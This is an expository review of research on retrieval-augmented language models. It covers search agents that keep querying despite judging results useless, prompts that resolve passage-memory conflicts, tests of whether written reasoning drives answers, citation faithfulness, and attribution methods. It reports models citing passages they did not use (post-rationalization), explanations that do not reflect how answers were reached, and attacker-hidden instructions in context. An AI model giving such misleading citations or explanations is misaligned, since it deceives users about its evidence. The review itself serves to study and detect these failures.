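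Models may search badly because what they register about their need for a tool has little influence on whether they call it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) bases its definition of a necessary tool on each model's own performance. Probes could often read both the need for a tool and the coming call from the hidden states. But in the late layers, at the last token before the model acts, the two directions were nearly at right angles. Moving the hidden state along one would barely change the reading along the other. (The need could still influence the call through earlier layers.)

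Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between what agents write and what they do in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. They gave agents a search tool and up to eight actions to answer each question, which required two facts. In some runs, the tool returned only paragraphs about other subjects. They asked a copy of the agent whether each result was useful, so that asking wouldn't disturb the run. In the runs where the tool returned only unrelated paragraphs, the copies called the results useless 97–100% of the time.

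The agents mostly kept searching anyway. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents went on to answer at most 7% of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one on its own. When the researchers forced it to answer there, it got 114 right.

The open-weight models also wrote such judgments in their own reasoning, and these agreed with the copies' judgments 87–96% of the time. After five written judgments of "useless" in a row, three of the four models answered at most 0.4% of the questions, and Qwen3-32B answered 6%. In the logs, an agent repeatedly writes that the results are irrelevant and then searches again.

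To find out what does make agents stop, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions at the same step. If useless results prompt an agent to answer, it should answer more often when every result so far was useless than when the latest was useless but an earlier one was useful. The four open-weight models did the opposite, answering 2 to 11 percentage points less often when every result was useless. Showing the smaller models a running count of their useless results didn't reverse this.

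A reasoning mode made Qwen3-32B stop calling a failing tool earlier, even in some cases where the tool would have recovered. When the tool kept failing, the model answered from memory on 97% of questions, up from 11% without the reasoning mode. But when the tool recovered after two failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions.

A rule outside the model did work. After five judgments of "useless" in a row, the software forced the agent to answer. This raised the average success rate of the four open-weight models and Claude Haiku by 2.6 to 9.7 points. For three of the open-weight models, a keyword search of the written reasoning worked almost as well as the copy's judgments. The written judgments were therefore accurate enough to be useful, even though the agents hardly acted on them. The failures in this experiment were artificial, but the gap between the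 agents' judgments and their actions remained when the useless paragraphs were on the right topic and harder to recognize.

Logs can also show where a search went wrong. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested agents on 540 questions that each depended on a particular paper. It used the logs to separate three kinds of failure: the paper never appeared in the results, it appeared but the agent didn't open it, or the agent tried to open it and still answered wrongly. Keyword search gave 24.6% accuracy, compared with 17.8% for raw search. Keyword search made the paper appear more often, but it also led to more failures of the second kind, which accuracy figures alone don't show.

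The number of searches is even harder to interpret. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), when agents disagreed on a question, the correct ones had made 14 fewer searches on average. A long search often means the agent isn't finding what it needs. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) found that each additional search turned up fewer new facts, and one agent found almost none from the 16th search onwards. The count is also an unreliable sign of bad documents. In *DeepStress* (2026), agents based on GPT models generally searched more as the documents got worse, while most specialized open-weight agents changed little.

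### Making the model write out the conflict

A search log doesn't show how an agent weighs a passage against its memory. Chen and colleagues designed a prompt that asks the model to write this out. Their method, Context-Driven Decomposition (CDD), has five steps:

1. Extract the answer that the context implies.
2. State the answer from the model's own knowledge.
3. Compare the two answers and decide whether they conflict.
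4. If they do, find the premises that cause the conflict and check them against established history or science.
5. Resolve the conflict and give the most reliable answer.

For the bridge, the model would write 1937 and then 1932, note that the dates conflict, identify the sentence containing 1937 as the cause of the conflict, and choose one of the dates.

To test CDD, Chen and colleagues built a dataset called Epi-Scale from 2,250 examples, drawn equally from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and FEVER (a fact-checking dataset). Each example has its original passage and a version that Gemini 2.5 Flash corrupted in one of four ways. In a manual check of 200 corrupted passages, 92% contained a valid conflict. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered the questions with these passages:

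| Prompt | Swapped names | Contradictions | Shifted times | Distractors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 43.7% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 44.7% |
| Standard RAG | 58.4% | 56.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 63.0% |
| Conflict-aware instruction | 79.3% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 69.2% | 73.5% |
| CDD | 88.0% | 83.2% | 71.3% | 69.9% | 78.1% |

Most of CDD's gain over standard RAG doesn't require written reasoning. The standard prompt tells the model to answer based on the context. The conflict-aware prompt tells it to prefer the more reliable information when the context contradicts established knowledge, and to write no intermediate reasoning. This instruction alone provides 10.5 points of the 15.1-point gain. CDD's advantage over the conflict-aware prompt is limited to swapped names and contradictions, where a single false claim causes the conflict. For shifted times and distractors, the confidence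 intervals overlap, so there is no clear evidence that CDD would help more with a misprinted opening year.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether any five steps would work as well as CDD's. Their sham prompt had the model restate the question, restate the passage, list the names, identify the type of question and then answer. It scored only 40.1%, so writing more is not enough. But the sham's last step was to answer based on the context, whereas CDD's is to give the most reliable answer, so the prompts differ in more than the content of the reasoning. The sham also scored far below standard RAG, which suggests that the sham prompt itself lowered the score. Chen and colleagues mention that the model's answers may have been in a format that the scoring program couldn't read.

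The accuracy figures don't show that CDD makes the model return to its memory. Without a passage, the model answered only 44.7% of the questions correctly. So on at least a third of the questions, it must have been right with CDD and a corrupted passage but wrong with no passage. Chen and colleagues explain that many corrupted passages still contain other evidence for the right answer.

A harsher test used 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, and gave the model the most common misconception as its only passage. Standard RAG scored 15.0% and CDD 62.0%. Chen and colleagues present this as a worst case, not as what a real search would return. The other 38% of CDD's answers may include refusals and hedged replies as well as misconceptions. They also didn't test the model without a passage, so the results don't show how much of the model's own knowledge CDD recovered.

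Asking the model for a numerical rating was less successful. In one variant, Gemini rated from 0 to 1 how likely the passage was to contradict the model's own answer, and the system used CDD only for ratings above 0.7. All the passages were corrupted, but only 30% of the cases passed this threshold. Accuracy was 68.5%, barely above the 67.5% expected from using CDD on a random 30% of cases.

CDD lowers accuracy when the retrieved passage is correct, and it needs extra computation. Chen and colleagues propose it as a diagnostic tool, not a general defence, so its value depends on whether the written steps show how the model reached its answer.

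### Corrupting the written steps

If the answer depends on the written steps, corrupting them should change it. Chen and colleagues inserted the sentence "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists" into the reasoning and made the model give its final answer. They measured causal sensitivity, the fall in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy before}-\text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}=\frac{78.1-28.0}{78.1}=64.1\%$$

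This is the result for CDD on Gemini. For ordinary step-by-step reasoning on the same model, causal sensitivity was only 4.1%. They then repeated the test on three Claude models:

| Model | Standard RAG | CDD | Causal sensitivity of CDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.0% | 78.1% | 64.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 81.2% | Between −3% and 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.6% | −2.7% |
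| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.4% | 82.0% | −1.3% |

A negative value means accuracy rose slightly after the corruption. CDD scored higher than standard RAG on all four models, but only Gemini's answers clearly depended on the written steps. The test provides no evidence that the Claude models' written reasoning improved their accuracy, though someone who read the reasoning and saw the improvement would naturally assume it did.

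The Gemini result is less clear than it looks because the inserted sentence both makes a false statement (there is no conflict) and gives an order (trust the context), so Gemini may simply have obeyed the order. Obedience doesn't fully explain the result, though, because standard RAG also tells the model to answer from the context, and it scored 63.0%, compared with 28.0% after the corruption. Cutting the reasoning off after step 2 also lowered accuracy, to 32.6%, which is below the score with no passage. Chen and colleagues suspect that the unfinished format prevented the model from giving a proper answer.

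A stricter proposed test changes only the facts in step 2. In the bridge example, a developer could change only the memory answer, from 1932 to 1930. If the final answer also became 1930, that would show the model had used what it wrote in step 2.

The Claude results have other problems. Causal sensitivity compares only total accuracy, so it would be zero if the corruption made 100 right answers wrong and 100 wrong answers right. Counting how many answers changed would avoid this. Chen and colleagues ran no paired significance tests, which would compare the results question by question. If the two runs are treated as independent samples of 2,250 questions, differences below about 2.3 points could easily be chance. Haiku gained 2.2 points from CDD, just below this threshold, and Opus gained 2.6, just above it. Only Sonnet's gain of 4.6 points is clearly larger. Gemini wrote the corrupted passages,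 which the Claude models resisted better from the start, so CDD had less room to help.

The model also writes its "memory" answer in step 2 with the passage in its context, and DisentQA's results show how much that can matter. Repeating the whole experiment may no longer be possible, because Google announced it would discontinue the Gemini model in June 2026.

### When a written explanation can be trusted

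Low causal sensitivity doesn't prove that the model made up its reasoning afterwards. A Claude model may have disregarded the inserted sentence because it contradicted the earlier steps, in which case those steps could still have shaped the answer. But low sensitivity could equally mean that the model would have given the same answer whatever it wrote.

High causal sensitivity shows that the model uses the explanation's text when it writes the final answer. The explanation can still be false about where that text came from. If step 2 gives 1932 because of a hint in the passage, the final answer may depend entirely on step 2, but the claim that 1932 came from memory would be false.

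Chen and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) showing that step-by-step explanations can be systematically misleading. They adapted their own corruption tests from Lanham and colleagues (2023). Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues in which agents noted in their reasoning a conflict with a tool's output but still used the wrong output in their answers. These findings don't show that written reasoning is always unrelated to the answer. The differences between Gemini and Claude suggest that developers have to test each model separately, and probably again after an update.

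Training can make written reasoning more useful. *From Evidence to Judgment* trained four open-weight models to judge each retrieved document, name the kind of disagreement among the documents, and then answer or decline. No untrained model had an F1 score above 0.43 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for declining when the documents were insufficient, while every trained model scored at least 0.82. With a short prompt, models trained on both the reasoning and the final answers did better on every measure than models trained only on the answers.

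These models learned from explanations written by a panel of other language models, not from measurements of what drives their own answers. Their better results show that writing the judgments down helps, but don't show that the judgments describe how the model chose. The study also covers only conflicts among documents, not conflicts with the model's memory. But Mishra and colleagues can test each stage separately by giving the model the correct judgments for that stage and seeing which scores change. Unlike Chen and colleagues' inserted sentence, this adds information without telling the model to trust anything.

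A developer can also give a written judgment an effect by having software act on it, as Self-RAG and Zhang and colleagues' stopping rule do. If a program removes every passage the model has labelled irrelevant and generates the answer from the rest, the labels determine which passages the model can use.

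## Do citations and warnings show users which evidence counted?

Someone who asks an assistant when the bridge opened might see "The bridge opened in 1932 [2]", with a link to the second retrieved passage and perhaps a quotation from it. Some systems also add a hedge such as "probably", or a notice that the sources disagree. The user doesn't see probe readings or conflict scores.

Passage 2 may only match an answer the model would have given from memory anyway. A reader who follows the link will see 1932 on the page and probably conclude that the assistant got the year there, which may be false.

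*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. If the model instead answers from memory and then attaches a passage that seems to fit, the paper calls this post-rationalization. The difference matters most for facts that change. When a bridge's toll goes up, a model that answers from memory could give the old toll and cite the page with the new one.

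### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to give answers with citations. The model answered real search questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a passage the model hadn't cited for it, and asked the question again. The phrase alone doesn't support the answer, so adding it shouldn't lead the model to cite that passage.

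When a reply repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but not cited in the first answer, and 55% if the first answer had cited it for something else. The 57% was measured after deliberate tampering, so the statement in the paper's abstract that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness doesn't give the share of everyday citations that do.

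Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control that measures how often the model cites the same passage with nothing planted in it. When they planted four words in a retrieved but uncited passage, the citation moved to that passage for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of statements on three Wikipedia-based datasets, and for 2.9% on a dataset of web text. They describe the Wikipedia rate as about one in seven, but pooling the three datasets gives 12.9%, which is closer to one in eight.

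The researchers chose some passages because the first answer had already cited them for another sentence. In the control, without planting, 100% of replies cited such a passage somewhere. After planting, 79–90% did, so this high rate is not evidence that planting caused the citations.

In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the article was still in the prompt. So matching words can determine which passage a model cites. The example doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model could have read the name in the article and then chosen the citation by matching words. The prompt also allowed only one citation per sentence, so the model had to choose between the two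 passages. Khan and Bhuyan add that citing the altered summary could count as following the instructions, since it now contains the words of the answer.

They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was 3 points worse on the web dataset. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, so a small improvement remains possible.

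### Changing the date in the passage

A more direct way to find where an answer came from is to change the fact itself. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took a number or date that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. They counted an answer as coming from memory if the model repeated the original value, and from the passages if it gave the new one. For two models, they varied the size of the change:

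| Change to the date | From memory, Qwen2.5-7B | From memory, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

With changes of 18–40 years, the rates for six models ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Changing 1932 to 1937 would belong in the first row. As in ClashEval, models rejected larger changes more often, so the test partly measures resistance to bad evidence. A model could have taken 1932 from the original passage and still reject an edited passage that says 1782.

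In the four larger models, 89–100% of the answers from memory had a citation, about the same share as answers from the passages. Since no passage still contained the original value, those citations pointed to passages that gave a different one. One reply dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1037 and cited two passages, although the edited passages gave 1866.

Developers often check citations with a second model that judges whether the passage supports the claim. In this experiment, such a checker did no better than guessing at telling answers from memory apart from answers based on the passages. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models picking citations that agree with what they have written. That would defeat the checker in everyday use, where the passage and the model's memory usually agree, but it can't explain the failure here. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the answer's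 value for none of the 35 answers from memory, but for 96.5% of the cited answers based on the passages. The checker was missing plain contradictions, since a simple text search for the value would have separated the two groups almost perfectly.

The editing has to cover the passages' titles too. In an earlier version, Abbas and colleagues left the titles unchanged, so a model could still read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

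### Why citations and answers can come apart

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that decide whether to add a citation. They asked questions such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a passage that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activity from one run to the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

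The model's decision to cite a passage depended heavily on whether the passage mentioned the same name as the question. Activity at the answer was not among the strongest influences. When the researchers amplified the relevant components by 20%, over 90% of the missing citations appeared and the answers hardly changed. A model can therefore gain a citation without changing how it answers. The detailed analysis covers one small model and questions with a single sentence pattern, so we can't infer from it how often this happens in practice.

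A citation can also mislead when the model has read only a summary of the linked page. Some systems shorten retrieved passages to save computation, but a user who follows the link will normally see the original page. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) measured citations after a system had summarized the passages to about 8% of their length. The summaries supported 86% of the citations, but the original text supported only 12%. The exact gap is uncertain because the same automatic checker located the original sentences and judged whether they supported the claim, and no people independently checked its results.

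### ContextCite: measuring influence by removing sentences

A developer can also ignore the model's own citations and measure which sentences influenced the answer. ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, does this in five steps:

1. Have the model answer from the full context, and split the context into sentences.
2. Make random versions of the context in which each sentence has a 50% chance of remaining.
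3. For each version, compute the probability of the original answer, without having the model write a new one.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts this probability from which sentences remain.
5. Read each sentence's weight in the formula as its influence.

If $f(v)$ is the probability of the original answer and $v_j$ is 1 when sentence $j$ remains and 0 when it doesn't, the formula is

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}\approx b+\sum_j w_jv_j$$

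The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many to exactly zero, which suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random versions of a 98-sentence context were enough.

Random removal also helps with redundant evidence, where removing one sentence at a time shows no effect. Suppose two sentences say that the bridge opened in 1937, and the model gives that answer with probability 0.70 if at least one remains and 0.05 if neither does. Random removal deletes both in about a quarter of the versions, and a fit without the penalty gives each sentence a weight of about 1.9. A single sentence with the same effect would get 3.8.

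Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated ContextCite with two models on questions and news summaries. With 32 versions of the context, it matched or beat simpler methods based on attention, word meaning or removing one sentence at a time. When an attacker had hidden an instruction in the context, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential source over 95% of the time.

Later methods mainly try to use less computation to predict the effect of removing a source. *AttriBoT* (2024) uses a smaller stand-in model and discards unpromising sources early. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns to predict the effect from the model's attention.

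### What the weights leave out

ContextCite's weights don't show how much memory contributed. If a passage that gives 1932 raises the probability of that answer from 0.80 to 0.97, its sentence gets a weight of about 2.1. A display based on the weights would highlight the sentence without showing that the model would probably have answered 1932 anyway. The constant $b$, here about 1.4, reflects how likely the answer was without the passage, but ContextCite returns only the weights. Even $b$ doesn't measure how much memory contributed when the passage was present. If a display converted the weights into percentages, they would be shares of the context's influence only.

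Abbas and colleagues tested whether ContextCite could identify which answers a model gave from memory. On Qwen2.5-7B it scored 0.507, and guessing would score 0.5. The methods that Trinh and colleagues tested had similar results. The good results above were for a different task, predicting the effect of removing text.

The best of the ten methods they compared measured how the model's predictions for the disputed value changed when the context was removed. These methods scored about 0.79 on average across six models. But the researchers had specified which value to examine. When the software had to search the whole answer for suspicious numbers, the score for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

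Even this signal mostly shows what the model can answer from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested values without any passage, but it followed the edited passage on 191 of them. A label saying "the model already knew this" would be true for all 220, but on those 191 it would wrongly suggest that memory had supplied the answer. When the researchers used the signal to flag answers from memory, at most 45% of the flags were right for any model. They tested only output probabilities, so probes that read hidden states might do better.

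### Warnings that sources disagree

Some models point out a suspicious source without being asked. In about a quarter of the cases with an edited value, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false value but questioned it. One reply said that the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029, then warned that the dates seemed too high and might be an error. The smaller Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B did this in under 1% of cases, so developers can't rely on these warnings.

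*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks for disagreements before it answers. It retrieves five documents and compares every pair with a small classifier, which passes uncertain pairs to a language model. It then handles each conflict by type. If a 2010 guideline recommends 400 units of vitamin D and a 2020 guideline recommends 600–800, it favours the newer one and notes the change. For contradictory facts, it favours the source it rates as most credible, and for differences of opinion, it presents each view. The user gets an answer with notes about the conflict, source attributions and a statement of confidence.

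ConflictRAG detects conflicts between the documents and the model's memory by having the model answer with and without the documents and comparing the answers. This method was 81% accurate on 100 examples. If the answers differ, the system follows the documents, so it would choose a misprinted 1937 over a correctly remembered 1932. The warning would help the user only if it mentioned 1932.

A language model judged ConflictRAG's answers. On ConflictQA, a set of questions with conflicting evidence, it rated 68.9% correct, compared with 63.1% for the best competing method. On another dataset, leaving out the notes lowered correctness by 1.3 points and cut a transparency rating from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5. Wang and colleagues conclude that the notes serve the user's experience, but a language model gave the transparency ratings and the paper reports no user study. People checked samples of the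 conflict labels and the judge's verdicts. The human labels for TCR's conflict score and the human study by Mishra and colleagues also validated scores, and neither measured how those scores affect readers.

The format may also have raised the judge's scores. When the researchers removed the notes from finished answers, the correctness scores fell by 2.2–2.5 points. The paper doesn't report whether more confidently worded answers were right more often, which a user would need to know to interpret the statement of confidence.

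The detector could also produce false warnings. Its reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that it wrongly flags about 5% of document pairs that don't conflict. If these errors were independent, about 40% of questions with ten pairs and no conflict would get a false warning. The errors probably aren't independent, so the real rate may be lower, but a developer should measure it on ordinary searches before showing warnings to users.

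### What people prefer and what helps them

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how features of an answer affect people who read it. After watching 16 people use ChatGPT, they ran a preregistered experiment with 308 participants, who answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta. The researchers controlled whether Theta's answer was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it had clickable sources:

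| Feature | Confidence and ratings | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Sources | Higher | Higher, but less than with explanations | Lower |

The first column shows that, with either feature, participants felt more confident in their own answers and rated Theta's justification more highly. A company that chose features by these ratings would include both, but only sources helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

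Participants also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This result is less certain, because the contradictions occurred naturally in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers rather than being added at random. Those 3 questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

Sources probably help partly because some people check them. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that checking sources made people better at deciding when to rely on an answer, although they still accepted some wrong ones. But a citation can also reassure people who don't check it. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and Aral in which even incorrect citations could increase trust.

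Outside such experiments, few people seem to open the links. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over and clicking on references, at only about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction scores were still mostly above 4.0, so satisfaction is a poor sign that people have checked an answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing records and found that people very rarely clicked on sources cited in Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, though it counted clicks on only the first three cited links.

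Opening the link doesn't help if the page contains the misprint. A notice that another source or the model's memory gives 1932 would offer users a reason to look further. Kim and colleagues' result on contradictions suggests that people may respond to visible disagreement, but their participants had to find the right answer, not identify the source behind an answer like Theta's.

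## What do visibility and control cost?

Finding out why an assistant answered 1937, or getting it to answer 1932 instead, requires training, computing time, access to the model or some loss of accuracy. The published figures are incomplete because most papers measure only one or two of these. In the table, "extra runs" means the additional times the model is run for one answer, and "time per token" is relative to ordinary RAG in the same study. A dash marks a missing figure.

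| Method | Access needed | Training needed | Extra runs | Time per token | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-Driven Decomposition | API | None | About 2 runs' worth | – | – |
| ContextCite | Answer probabilities | None | About 32 scoring runs | – | – |
| Probe | Hidden states | Small classifier | 0 | – | – |
| Steering vector | Hidden states | None, but needs example prompts | 0 | – | – |
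| SPARK | Weights | Gates only | 0 | – | Up to about 0.01% more parameters |
| CAD | Token scores | None | 1 | 1.8–1.9× | – |
| FIDES | Token scores, hidden states | None | 1 | 2.0–2.1× | – |
| TCR | Input vectors | Encoders, soft prompt, small networks | 0, plus two encoders | 1.06× | 0.3 GB, probably without the encoders |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | Weights | Reinforcement learning on 8 H100 GPUs | 0 | – | – |
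| TRACE | Weights | Small add-on, trained on RTX 4090 GPUs | 0 | – | – |

The last two methods train the model to choose its source well and show no signal.

### Running the model more than once

Decoding methods that compare runs of the model with and without the passage take about twice as long as ordinary RAG, mostly because of the second run. On Llama-3-8B, Yu and colleagues measured 31.4 milliseconds per token for ordinary RAG, 59.6 for CAD and 64.5 for FIDES. Computing FIDES's three signals added only 8% to CAD's time on this model and 11% on Qwen3-8B.

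These timings are for one question at a time on a single GPU. Processing both versions of the prompt together might shorten the delay, although it would take the same amount of computation. Ye and colleagues report a much smaller slowdown from adding CD², another contrastive decoding method, to TCR. Speed fell from 26.7 to 22.5 tokens per second, which is 19% more time per token. They don't describe how they ran the test, so the two results are hard to reconcile.

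A developer who only wants to measure the passage's influence can do so after the answer is written, with one extra pass in which the model scores all the answer's tokens without the passage. This is faster than a second run at every step of writing, because the model doesn't have to process the tokens one after another. ContextCite uses the same method to score the answer under its 32 versions of the context.

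Context-Driven Decomposition (CDD), which has the model write out both answers and resolve the conflict, works through any API. Chen and colleagues estimate that it takes about as much computation as three standard RAG calls, depending on how much the model writes. Their cheaper version uses decomposition only for the 30% of questions where the model rates a conflict as likely, so the average cost is

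$$0.7\times1+0.3\times3=1.6$$

calls per question. But choosing the same share of questions at random would have been almost as accurate.

The 1.6 also excludes the rating itself. The rating prompt compares the passage with the model's own answer, so the system may need one call to get that answer and another to rate the conflict. If each used as much compute as a standard call, the total would be 3.6 standard calls, more than decomposing every question. The real total is probably lower because a rating is much shorter than an answer, but the saving is still smaller than a total of 1.6 would give.

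### What TCR's figures leave out

TCR, which feeds three conflict scores to the model through a soft prompt, seems to add much less overhead. It adds 21 million parameters (0.3%) and raises memory use from 17.8 to 18.1 GB. It generates 26.7 tokens per second, compared with 28.3 for a plain prompt, so a 100-token answer takes about 0.2 seconds longer. RAAT, which has the most overhead in the same comparison, adds 100 million parameters and 1.1 GB, and generates 24.6 tokens per second.

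These figures probably don't include TCR's two encoders. Ye and colleagues built both on "the SFR retrieval model" without naming a version. The best-known version, Salesforce's SFR-Embedding-Mistral, has about 7 billion parameters, but 0.3 GB holds only 150 million at the usual two bytes each.

The figure of 21 million parameters is also about what the soft prompt and the small networks that go with it would need, so the paper's table seems to count only those parts. For Llama-3-8B, 20 soft tokens contain about 82,000 numbers, and one network layer that turns 4,096 numbers into another 4,096 has about 17 million parameters.

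Two separate encoders with 7 billion parameters each would take up about 28 GB, more than the model that writes the answer. Smaller encoders, or one shared encoder with two small add-ons, would need less. The encoders would also delay the start of the answer, and a figure in tokens per second may not include that delay. A developer could reduce it by encoding the passages in advance, leaving only the question to encode when a user asks it.

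### When decomposition pays off

Accuracy can be a bigger cost than computation. Chen and colleagues ran both prompts on the same questions with clean and corrupted passages:

| Prompt | Clean passages | Corrupted passages |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 84.9% | 63.0% |
| CDD | 67.2% | 78.1% |

CDD gains 15.1 points on corrupted passages and loses 17.7 on clean ones. If a share $x$ of questions come with a corrupted passage, CDD is more accurate overall only when

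$$15.1x>17.7(1-x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad x>\frac{17.7}{32.8}\approx0.54$$

If these rates hold elsewhere, using CDD on every question would raise accuracy only if more than about 54% of them came with a corrupted passage. If one passage in fifty were corrupted, CDD would lower accuracy by about 17 points. The sceptical version of Intent-Guided Decoding would break even if about one passage in ten were false.

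Chen and colleagues call the two prompts statistically tied because their harmonic means are 72.2% and 72.3%. The harmonic mean falls below the ordinary average when accuracy on clean and corrupted passages differs, so it isn't the accuracy a user would see. With equal numbers of clean and corrupted passages, standard RAG would be 1.3 points more accurate.

Strangely, CDD does better on corrupted passages than on clean ones. Its high score on corrupted passages could come from the evidence that survives in many of them, or from scoring that accepts partial or hedged answers, as Chen and colleagues suggest. Neither explains its low score on clean passages. There, CDD may be detecting conflicts between a correct passage and the model's own wrong answer, which would be common because the model got most of these questions wrong without a passage. If so, the break-even point would be lower for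 questions the model knows well and higher for obscure ones.

The conflict-aware instruction takes less compute than CDD and provided most of its gain without any written reasoning. But the comparison of clean and corrupted passages covers only CDD and standard RAG, so a developer would have to measure how much the instruction lowers accuracy on clean passages before choosing it.

### A formula for the value of a detector

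A system could avoid much of the loss on clean passages by intervening only when a detector finds a conflict. Ye and colleagues derive a formula for how often such a system would be wrong. It uses six rates, and the values here are illustrative, not measurements of TCR:

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | Share of questions with bad retrieval | 20% |
| $\alpha$ | Share of bad retrievals that the detector misses | 15% |
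| $\gamma$ | Share of good retrievals that cause a false alarm | 10% |
| $\varepsilon$ | Error rate with good retrieval and no warning | 10% |
| $\beta$ | Error rate after a warning | 20% |
| $\zeta$ | Error rate when the detector misses bad retrieval | 60% |

The excess error $\Delta$ is the amount by which the overall error rate exceeds $\varepsilon$:

$$\Delta=(1-\rho)\gamma(\beta-\varepsilon)+\rho\big[(1-\alpha)\beta+\alpha\zeta-\varepsilon\big]$$

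The first part covers good retrievals, where a false alarm raises the error rate from $\varepsilon$ to $\beta$. The second covers bad retrievals, which lead to errors at rate $\beta$ if the detector catches them and $\zeta$ if it doesn't. With the values in the table:

$$\Delta=0.8\times0.1\times0.1+0.2\,(0.85\times0.2+0.15\times0.6-0.1)=0.008+0.032=0.04$$

The system's error rate is therefore 4 percentage points higher than it would be with perfect retrieval and no warnings. False alarms add 0.8 points, bad retrievals that the detector catches add 1.7, and bad retrievals that it misses add 1.5. Without a detector, the increase would be $0.2\times(0.6-0.1)$, or 10 points, so the detector prevents 6 of those points.

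That comparison assumes that the bad passages the detector catches would have done as much damage as the ones it misses. They might have done less, since obvious errors may be easier both for a detector to catch and for a model to reject. In ClashEval, models rejected larger alterations more often.

The result also depends heavily on how common bad retrieval is. If bad retrieval affects only 2% of questions and the other rates stay the same, the excess error is 1.3 points with the detector and 1.0 without it, so the detector does slightly more harm than good. The detector breaks even at about 3%. Ye and colleagues conclude from their formula that it is crucial to miss few conflicts, but they assume that false alarms are rare and that warnings barely raise the error rate. When nearly all passages are good, false alarms can matter more than missed conflicts. TCR's published F1 score and area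 under the curve don't show how it would do here, because neither gives the missed-conflict and false-alarm rates at a chosen threshold.

The formula uses the same $\beta$ for correct warnings and false alarms, but CDD's error rate was 21.9% on corrupted passages and 32.8% on clean ones. Using separate rates gives a better estimate of how much a detector would help CDD. If the detector missed 15% of corrupted passages and raised false alarms on 10% of clean ones, CDD would break even with standard RAG when about 12% of passages were corrupted, compared with 54% when CDD is used on every question. With 20% corrupted, overall accuracy would be 81.7% with the detector, 80.5% for standard RAG, and 69.4% for CDD on every question.

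A detector this good may be hard to build. Chen and colleagues' rating missed about 70% of the corrupted passages, and its false-alarm rate is unknown.

### Knowledgeable-R1: practising with and without the passage

A developer could instead train the model to choose the right source without detecting or reporting conflicts. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents Knowledgeable-R1, which does this with reinforcement learning.

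During training, the model writes some answers from the question alone and others from the question and a passage. The method then takes the answers written without the passage and computes how probable the model finds them when the passage is present. It compares these remembered answers with the ones written from the passage:

$$\text{advantage}=\frac{\text{reward}-\text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}$$

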